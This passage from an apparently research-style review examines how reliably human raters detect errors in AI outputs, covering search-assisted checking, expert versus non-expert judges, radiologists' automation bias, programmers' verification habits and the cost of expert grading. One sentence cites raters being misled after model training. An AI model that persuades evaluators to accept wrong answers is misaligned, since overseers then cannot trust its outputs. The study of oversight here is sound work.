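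The change in confidence is more troubling. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, and the bonus in the second wave did not prevent it. Recchia and colleagues show this rise in charts of the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a person gave to GPT-4's answer) without stating its size in the main text. Their regressions do give sizes for several related effects:

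- The odds that people gave to the correct option were 3.21 times higher at the end than before they saw GPT-4's answer.
- Most of that increase came during the research, which multiplied the odds by 2.17.
- For people with the guidance, the overall increase was smaller by a factor of 0.85.
- People moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, by a factor of about 2.

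The last result shows that people could partly tell good answers from bad ones. The doubling of the odds during research is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions. People who grew more confident in all of its answers would also have given the correct option higher odds on average.

Confidence in wrong answers should have fallen. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes a person's log-odds as follows:

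new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if the answer is wrong)].

When the answer is wrong, the added term averages zero or less for anyone who weighs the evidence correctly, so an average rise means that people gave the evidence more weight in the answer's favor than it deserved. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's statements. A legal answer may cite five rules correctly and misapply one of them, so a rater who confirms the five rules has learned little about whether the conclusion is right.

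Two of the ten people who researched without seeing an AI answer scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the other 106. Two others in that group scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have lowered good researchers' scores and raised weak ones', but Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately, and ten people are too few to tell.

### Searching for news that is false

Web pages can repeat the error a rater is trying to check. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, with and without searching online. Professional fact-checkers, usually five or six per article, also rated the articles, and their most common verdict was treated as the correct answer.

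The table gives the change in the share of articles that people rated true when they searched, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Within 48 hours of publication | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Within 48 hours | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Several months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
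| 4. COVID-19 articles, within 72 hours | Same people, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Within 72 hours, Google search required | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to rate false articles true in all five experiments, by about a fifth in the first four. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. Some of the change could come from judging the same article twice, but the experiments that compared separate groups also found the effect.

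If the fifth experiment had used equal numbers of true and false articles, the searchers would still have been more accurate overall, because belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones.

A browser extension in that experiment recorded what Google returned. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% got at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Searching increased belief in false articles mainly among people whose results included at least a tenth unreliable links. People who got only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so people who got poor results may also have differed in other ways.

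People were led to unreliable sites partly by their search terms. In about 9% of searches, they pasted in the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that used the phrase "engineered famine," searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets rarely use such phrases, so searching for them leads to what Aslett and colleagues call a data void, where the only available coverage supports the false story.

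The fact-checkers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so some of the "false" articles were probably open to dispute. The experiments ran between 2019 and 2021, and search engines have changed since.

No formal critique of the study seems to have been published. A *Nature* editorial the following month, *How online misinformation exploits ‘information voids’*, accepted the finding and called for search companies to work with providers of reliable evidence. Another series of experiments, *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, also found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true stories, but that seeing the full article or its source helped people tell true stories from false ones.

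### Experiments in which searching helped

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, reached a more favorable conclusion, even though 165 of the articles they started with came from an earlier study by members of Aslett's team. Crowdworkers rated how misleading each article was on a seven-point scale. One group only opened the article. A second also had to search for evidence for or against it and paste in the best link they found, and a third reviewed links submitted by the second. The correlation between one crowdworker's ratings and one journalist's was 0.46 without research and 0.52 with either searching or supplied links. Between two journalists, it was 0.65.

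These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Aslett and colleagues. Correlation measures how well people separate more misleading articles from less misleading ones, and it can improve even if people become more willing to believe both kinds. The tasks also differed. Resnick and colleagues asked raters for evidence on either side, and the raters searched weeks or months after publication, when more corrections may have been available.

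Some of the improvement may also come from differences in who stayed in the study. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research, so the searchers who passed may have been more careful people.

Resnick and colleagues paid $0.50 for a rating without research and $1 for one with it. They estimate that matching a single journalist would take eleven raters without research, costing $5.50, but only $4 with research. However, their results table lists about eight raters without research, which would also cost $4. The benefit of research is clearer in comparisons with panels of journalists. Sixteen raters who searched, costing $16, matched a panel of three journalists, whereas 54 who did no research, costing $27, did not match even two. Searching appears to have reduced the mistakes that crowdworkers share, which averaging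 their ratings can't remove.

In a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were skeptical from the start, and the study again compared the same people before and after searching. Still, it shows that searching can move people's ratings in the right direction on a topic where Aslett and colleagues found the opposite.

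### Recent trials with AI answers

News articles are an imperfect stand-in for AI outputs. If a model invents a quotation, the web probably contains no copies of it, so a search won't find false support. But if the model learned a common misconception from web pages, a search may return those same pages. More recent trials have used AI answers instead of news articles.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The crowdworkers could open two evidence documents in the same window with one click. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time.

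That is well below the 57% of wrong verdicts that people accepted in Si and colleagues' experiment when they had passages and an explanation. But people could avoid deciding, without penalty, by choosing "do more research", and they did so for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. Only four of the eight verdicts were wrong, so the result depends heavily on those four claims. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

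The study by Warren and colleagues shows that people will open evidence if it is close at hand. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which people clicked on an AI answer's source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Explanations reduced checking. In the group given only the documents, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also got a written explanation. However, participants did not accept wrong verdicts significantly more often when they had explanations.

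People may accept a chatbot's errors even when they have a search engine available. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 participants who answered quiz questions, summarized articles and planned trips using a chatbot with plausible errors planted in its answers and a search engine beside it on the screen. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the participants who relied most on the chatbot tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip understanding the task first. Some hesitated over a planted error but accepted it anyway.

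### Three conditions for search to protect a rater

A search exposes a wrong answer only if the rater can find evidence that is independent of the model and understand what it implies.

Evidence is independent when it would look different if the answer were wrong, so a web page that copied the same false story is not independent. The rater's choice of query can also make search results less independent. A rater who looks up only the statements in a model's answer will mostly find pages about those statements, and may miss a rule or exception that the model left out.

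Retrieval fails when the evidence does not exist yet, when the search terms bring up other material, or when the program that selects passages misses the sentence that matters. Raters can easily mistake a failed search for confirmation, because they still get a page full of relevant text.

Understanding depends on subject knowledge, and a lack of it presumably also limits non-experts who use the web to answer graduate-level science questions. AI judges with search tools face the same three conditions, but can read many more pages.

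| Study | Where search broke down |
|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, passages only | Mostly understanding; retrieval was incomplete for 18.5% of claims |
| Si and colleagues, passages and explanation | Probably understanding, since people had the same passages but may have read them in light of the model's verdict |
| Recchia and colleagues | Probably understanding, and independence where people searched only for the model's own statements |
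| Aslett and colleagues | Independence, because some results repeated the false story, and retrieval, because reliable coverage was scarce or hard to find |
| Warren and colleagues | Unclear; people had the documents and still used about a third of the wrong verdicts |

Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google returned, but the other studies give only indirect evidence about the cause. Recchia and colleagues' screen recordings could show whether people who stayed with a wrong answer never reached the decisive page or misread it. Better search tools would help in the first case, and raters who know the subject would help in the second.

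The order of the steps may matter too. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw the AI's verdict saw it before they finished examining the evidence. Raters could instead search first, commit to a verdict and only then read the model's answer. That would take no more searching, but without the model's answer as a starting point, raters might miss errors in details they had not thought to look up.

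## Comparisons of expert and non-expert judges

Raters who know a subject may be able to answer a question themselves and compare their answer with the AI's. They may also be able to spot an error in the AI's answer, sometimes without knowing the correct one. People can have either ability without the other. A mathematician may find the gap in a proof within minutes even if they could never have proved the theorem themselves, and someone who knows a fact may still miss a mistake about it.

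People can overlook errors that they have the knowledge to catch, as in the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although the story is about Noah. The participants knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be distorted, yet they answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. Presentation also mattered a great deal. When participants instead judged whether a statement was true, and the statement began with the wrong name, they missed the error 26.5% of the time.

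Few researchers comparing experts with non-experts have shown them wrong answers and counted how many they accept. This is necessary to measure how well people notice errors, because an exam only measures whether they can answer the questions themselves.

### Graduate-level science questions

The best-known comparison uses GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) restates the results. Highly skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

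Random guessing among four options yields 25% on average. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, those who scored 34% knew 12% of the answers, and those who scored 65% knew 53%. Expertise helped people answer these questions far more than half an hour with a search engine did.

Neither group saw an AI's answer, so the scores don't measure how well anyone would resist a misleading one. Suppose raters wrote down their own answers first and approved the model's answer only when it matched. If their mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options, experts with GPQA's 65% accuracy would approve about 12% of the model's wrong answers and reject 35% of its right ones. The non-experts would approve about 22% of the wrong answers and reject 66% of the right ones. Both false positive rates are far below the 65% to 70% that Wen and colleagues measured after training, when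 raters read the model's argument. How easily raters are misled may therefore depend mostly on whether they give up their own answer after reading the model's, which GPQA didn't test.

Many researchers use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way guarantees a large gap between the two groups, as it does in the hard half of QuALITY, so the figures for the full set give a fairer comparison.

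### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment seemed to show that non-experts can get reliable work out of an unreliable model. People who chatted with a model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone, both on QuALITY and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge in many subjects. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

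In an appendix to their own study, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

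If cross-examination were exposing the model's errors, longer conversations should have gone with better answers. Recchia and colleagues propose that some of the gain on MMLU came from a simple strategy: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers, the model gets a share m right, and the person's knowledge has no connection with the model's. The pair's accuracy is then

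k + (1 − k)m,

which exceeds the model's own accuracy by k(1 − m). A person who knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest on a four-option test would score 47.5% alone. With a model's help, the same person would do as follows.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy of person and model | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75.5% | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |

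The person and the model together do better than either alone, even though the person never evaluates anything the model wrote. The advantage comes entirely from facts that the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as the model improves. The person in this example catches 30% of the model's errors however accurate the model is, but only because the example assumes that what the person knows is unrelated to what the model knows. A better model's remaining errors will probably be on more obscure questions, which fewer people can answer, so the share caught should fall too.

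The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions tend to produce both long conversations and wrong answers. The same pattern could appear even if questioning the model helped. The strategy also explains the QuALITY result less well, since few participants are likely to have known anything about the stories beforehand.

In an experiment separate from their trial of web research, Recchia and colleagues tested people who couldn't rely on their own knowledge. They asked 192 crowdworkers two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban grammar. Each person questioned GPT-3.5-turbo about four problems, spending about seven minutes on each. The researchers chose the problems so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

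This experiment also measured how often people noticed the model's errors. Each person faced one problem on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) reached the right answer. Only one of the 72 reported having known it already. In 20 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to notice. In 40 cases, people had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Non-experts can evidently catch some errors by questioning a model, but only 21% of the 192 people did so here.

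General reasoning ability did little to make up for a lack of subject knowledge. People's accuracy correlated weakly with their scores on tests of numeracy (r = 0.25) and logical deduction (r = 0.15), and not significantly with scores on two other reasoning tests.

### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

Medicine has the most direct experiments on whether expertise helps people notice errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

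| Radiologists | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were within three points of one another in accuracy, so a developer who tested raters only on correct outputs would have seen no reason to hire the very experienced ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the beginners, but they still misrated more than half of the images. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about two fifths less than they lowered the beginners', while moderate experience barely helped.

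The 54.5% of images that the veterans misrated is an upper limit on how often the suggestion misled them. A wrong rating may not match the suggested one, and readers sometimes make mistakes without any suggestion. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and didn't measure how readers performed unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the researchers simulated the AI, so the figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice and don't transfer directly to practice.

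A smaller experiment supplies the missing baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with the findings of a commercial AI product. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the falsely marked locations as certainly free of an aneurysm.

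| Radiologists | Reading alone | With the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Without the AI's marks, the groups were about equally good at reading these locations, so differences in ability can't explain why they responded differently to the marks. With the marks, the beginners lost most of their confidence and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The very experienced readers recommended the same number of scans as before, so expertise seemed to remove the effect here.

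But each group had only three people, and three unusually stubborn specialists would have produced the same result. Two senior neuroradiologists set the gold labels, because a more reliable imaging test was available for only one of the 20 scans. Very experienced readers may have matched the labels partly because they had similar training to those neuroradiologists.

The AI also helped the beginners, who found every aneurysm with it, up from 69% without it. All three groups read faster with the AI, so the veterans did not resist its false findings by spending more time on each scan.

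### How consistent is the medical evidence?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 medical studies with at least 30 participants each, a threshold that excludes both radiology experiments above. Expertise was the factor studied most often, but researchers usually measured its effect on overall performance with AI. AI assistance improved experts' and non-experts' answers about equally in nine studies, non-experts' answers more in six, and experts' answers more in two. Only two studies reported whether experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, and both found that they were.

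Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI outputs. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, though its size varies.

Expertise may protect against automation bias only when it matches the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with experiments that didn't. Those that found none had all given domain experts tasks that fit their work, while the bias appeared when experts did unfamiliar tasks. Five studies that found the bias had used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the decisions. Part of the apparent benefit of expertise may therefore come from caring about the result. The *International AI Safety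 Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Familiarity with AI, a different kind of expertise, seems to offer less protection. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI's predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 9 points among those who had. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The group given the original recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group given recommendations with planted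 errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The other three cases were the same for both groups, so if both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they occurred. The trial measured whether trained doctors notice errors, and many didn't. It had no untrained or less qualified group, so it can't show how much worse other people would have done.

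The way AI advice is presented may also affect how often experts follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. GPT-4's advice took the form of a short diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed the short diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time and the step-by-step version 30% of the time. They followed the top item on the ranked list 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong.

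That would be a large difference in how easily qualified specialists were persuaded, but the comparison is weak. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and the figures are based on only five, seven and four cases. On the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in all formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects of format among newer and longer-serving radiologists, and among generalists and subspecialists. They compared overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether longer-serving radiologists followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

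### Law, programming and military cadets

Comparable evidence from other fields is scarce. No experiment appears to have given the same wrong AI advice to both lawyers and laypeople. Recchia and colleagues used legal questions but mostly recruited people without legal experience. In programming, the closest evidence is a small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues that compared advanced programmers with beginners. The gap between the two groups reflects both their ability to notice a fault and their ability to repair it.

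*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the American public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The cadets had passed a demanding selection process, so the difference may have little to do with what they had learned. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

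### Overconfident experts

Experts may have the opposite weakness of rejecting correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that novices tend to rely on AI too much and experts too little. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors judged endoscopy findings in patients with Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the lining of the lower esophagus. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision after the AI had agreed with it, which is hard to explain as ordinary overconfidence. Non-experts were more likely to use correct advice to fix a mistake.

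Rejecting correct advice raises the evaluation error rate but not the false positive rate. The same self-confidence may protect experts from being misled, since Jackson and colleagues' review found that more self-confident clinicians were less susceptible to incorrect advice. But if experts reject correct answers that surprise them, a developer who trains a model on their ratings will teach it to repeat what experts already believe.

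Evidence that experts defer too much is a more serious objection to relying on them as raters, because deference lets wrong answers through. When the suggestion was wrong, over half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too. But hospitals also create pressures that a rating job would not. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up on the AI's findings even when they doubted them.

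The same experts can stubbornly keep their own judgment in some cases and defer to an AI in others. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, specialists made 560 estimates with the AI's help and switched to its side of the diagnostic cutoff in only 67. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

### When the model outperforms the expert

Experts are most useful as a check on a model when they know more than it does. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which supports this. People and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people.

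Language models already outperform physicians on some tasks. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access had better answers available but mostly failed to benefit from them. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians in gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests and recommending treatment.

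An expert who is less accurate than the model can still help find its errors. Suppose a model answers 95% of two-option questions correctly, an expert answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert answers 100 questions without seeing the model's answers, then rejects every model answer that differs from their own.

| | Expert approves | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (95) | 76 | 19 |
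| Model wrong (5) | 1 | 4 |

Of the 100 answers, the expert catches four of the five errors but also rejects 19 correct answers. If these verdicts were final, the expert would be wrong about 20% of the answers, while a rater who approved everything would be wrong about only 5%. Using the expert's ratings to train the model would often penalize correct answers. The ratings would be valuable for choosing which answers to check again, because a second, more careful check of the 23 rejected answers would cover four of the five errors. The calculation assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is unlikely if both learned from the same textbooks.

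Experts' advantage also depends on their answering before they see the model's answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a 2025 experiment in which 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Specialists did significantly better than non-specialists at first, but after everyone saw a language model's suggested diagnoses, the differences between levels were no longer significant. With seven physicians per level, the experiment could have missed real differences, and it measured how well physicians diagnosed the cases, not how well they resisted the model's errors. Still, developers who show experts the model's answer first may be paying for knowledge that has little influence on the rating.

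Experts might still be better at noticing errors even after they are no longer better at answering the questions. A chemist who couldn't have devised a synthesis may still see that one step would not work. Existing experiments don't settle this, because they rarely measure both abilities on the same questions. Researchers could ask experts and non-experts to answer GPQA-style questions alone, then show them a current model's answers and reasoning, with many wrong answers included. They would need to determine the correct answers from something other than expert opinion, such as laboratory results or patient outcomes. Otherwise, when the model was right and the experts were wrong, researchers would count the experts' mistake as a successful detection.

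## What people check in practice, and what expert checking has cost

People who use AI at work mostly decide for themselves how long to spend checking its outputs and which tools to use, whereas researchers set both in experiments. Most of the recent evidence on how people check in practice concerns programmers, who can check a model's work unusually quickly because running code takes seconds. The evidence on what expert checking costs comes from teams that hired professionals, scientists and mathematicians to grade AI outputs.

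### What programmers say they do

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. From a list of ways to validate code, 73.3% chose running it and looking at the output, 26.7% chose unit tests and 20.7% chose review by a colleague.

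In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who program to describe, in their own words, one recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. Nearly all the scientists were in the United States. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, 19.4% reading the code, 2.8% automated tests and 2.0% review by another person.

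How the surveys asked the question probably explains some of the gap between 26.7% and 2.8%. A list reminds people of things they sometimes do but might not think to write down when answering an open question. O'Brien and colleagues also counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite. When asked about their programming in general, 28.7% of the same scientists reported using unit tests regularly, ten times the share who mentioned tests in their account. Some of that difference may be real, since many of the tasks were small, such as reshaping a table or recoloring a chart, and few people would write a test for them.

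In both surveys, far more people run the code than test it systematically. A single run on a typical input will miss most faults that affect only a few inputs.

### Does experience change the habit?

In the Bangladeshi survey, about 10% to 13% of people in each experience band up to seven years of programming read thoroughly, compared with 50% to 53% in the bands above that. These percentages correspond to 8 of 72 people and 21 of 41. The scientists described checks that varied little with experience. Their confidence did vary, with less experienced programmers rating the AI's ability to do the task above their own and experienced programmers rating it below.

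*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compared 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background, all of whom produced software mainly by prompting an AI. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. Novices most commonly answered "often", and the only people who answered "never" were non-developers.

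All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code can look correct and behave incorrectly, and they didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted code they didn't fully understand. The non-developers were more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't follow what the AI had written. Warning non-developers that AI makes mistakes would probably do little, because they already know it does.

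Fawzy and colleagues then adjusted for how long and how heavily people had used AI for coding, and how much they programmed without it. A person's group no longer predicted how often they checked, but people who programmed more without AI checked more often, regardless of group. The group labels were noisy, however. Of 96 people whose answers the researchers could match to a screening question four weeks earlier, 25 had originally put themselves in a different group. This noise would weaken the apparent effect of the label even if professional background did matter.

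A rater's confidence is a poor substitute for a record of what they checked. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between scientists' confidence in their evaluations and which checks they reported. Scientists who were more confident in their evaluations also tended to be more confident in the tool and in themselves.

### Deadlines, unfamiliar subjects and the price of a check

For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a hackathon where teams had 28 hours to build a project. No team had rules about AI, yet all four said they wanted to check or adjust its output before using it. One student normally asked for code in small pieces and reworked each one. Under the deadline, the student let the AI write bigger chunks, and afterward worried about not being able to explain all of it.

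A software engineer at the same event was working on data science, an unfamiliar field, and often couldn't tell whether the AI was doing the right thing, though in familiar work the engineer could see when it was making things up. A longer deadline would have helped the student more than the engineer. Four volunteers from one event can't show how common either problem is.

Money can also discourage checking. One developer in the Bangladeshi study accepted code despite doubts because rejecting it would have wasted tokens already paid for. Another developer's team used cheap models for routine code and saved an expensive one for thorough verification. A third person wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me" after merging a change they had only skimmed, because the model had supplied a tidy summary of the unusual cases the change supposedly handled.

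Checking seems to be taking up a larger part of programmers' work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Participants reported a shift from creating code toward verifying it, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. But they also reported spending less time on most other tasks in the survey, so verification may take up a larger share of their work without taking more hours.

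### Why these surveys can't show how often people were fooled

These surveys could not measure a false positive rate because none included outputs that researchers already knew to be wrong. The nearest figure comes from Bangladesh, where 99.1% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

That figure is compatible with almost any error rate. Suppose a developer has accepted 500 pieces of AI-written code, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a bug that surfaces later. The chance that at least one contains such a bug is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A developer who accepted buggy code every day would give the same survey answer. The question also covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, so people who never recheck their code may underreport.

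The survey's correlations are more useful. Respondents who said they read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs (ρ = −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1), and those who said they accepted code because it "looks right" reported accepting more (ρ = 0.66). Because both answers are self-reported, the correlations could mean that reading protects people, or that respondents who like to think of themselves as careful report more reading and fewer bugs.

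People who truthfully report checking AI output may still miss many of its errors. Most participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could have said in a survey that they check AI-written code, yet they left most of the hidden faults in place.

### Professionals grading professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed public record of what expert grading costs. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and each task is based on real work by an experienced professional. The finished work consists of documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and similar files. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabeled versions of the finished work, some by people and some by AI models.

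An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, and a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task, so checking took 27% as long as doing the work. Software recorded the review times, while the professionals estimated how long their own tasks took and other experts corrected the estimates. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the 27% figure to 19%.

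GDPval graders also compared deliverables, taking style and formatting into account, rather than simply marking each one right or wrong. No answer key could show whether they had missed an error. The 109-minute figure covers only the first time each expert graded a given task. Later gradings would presumably be faster because the expert had already read the request and its reference files.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a review costs $86 and doing the task costs $361. They multiplied the time each took by the median American wage for the occupation, which works out to about $47 an hour for reviewing. They note that their experts were unusually experienced and that the true market price is probably higher.

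To score one model, the researchers had it attempt each of the 220 tasks three times and had three people grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons. They report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model took at least about 2,000 hours of expert time. If every comparison had taken the full 109 minutes, scoring would have taken 3,600 hours, worth $170,000 at median wages.

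Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate when reviewing a model's work saves any time. Suppose an expert looks at one attempt by a model and does the whole task personally if the attempt isn't good enough. Ignoring the model's own running time, this is faster than doing the task directly only if

(chance that the attempt is good enough) × 404 > 109,

which requires a chance above 27%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human professional's 12.5% of the time, and trying it first would have made the job slower. GPT-5's work won 39% of the time and would have made the job about 1.12 times as fast. Newer models should do better, but the calculation assumes that the expert never approves a bad deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

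### Grading a replication of a research paper

Longer work can take far longer to grade. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, AI agents tried to reproduce the experiments of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Graders marked each attempt pass or fail on each of a list of requirements, about 416 per paper and 8,316 in all.

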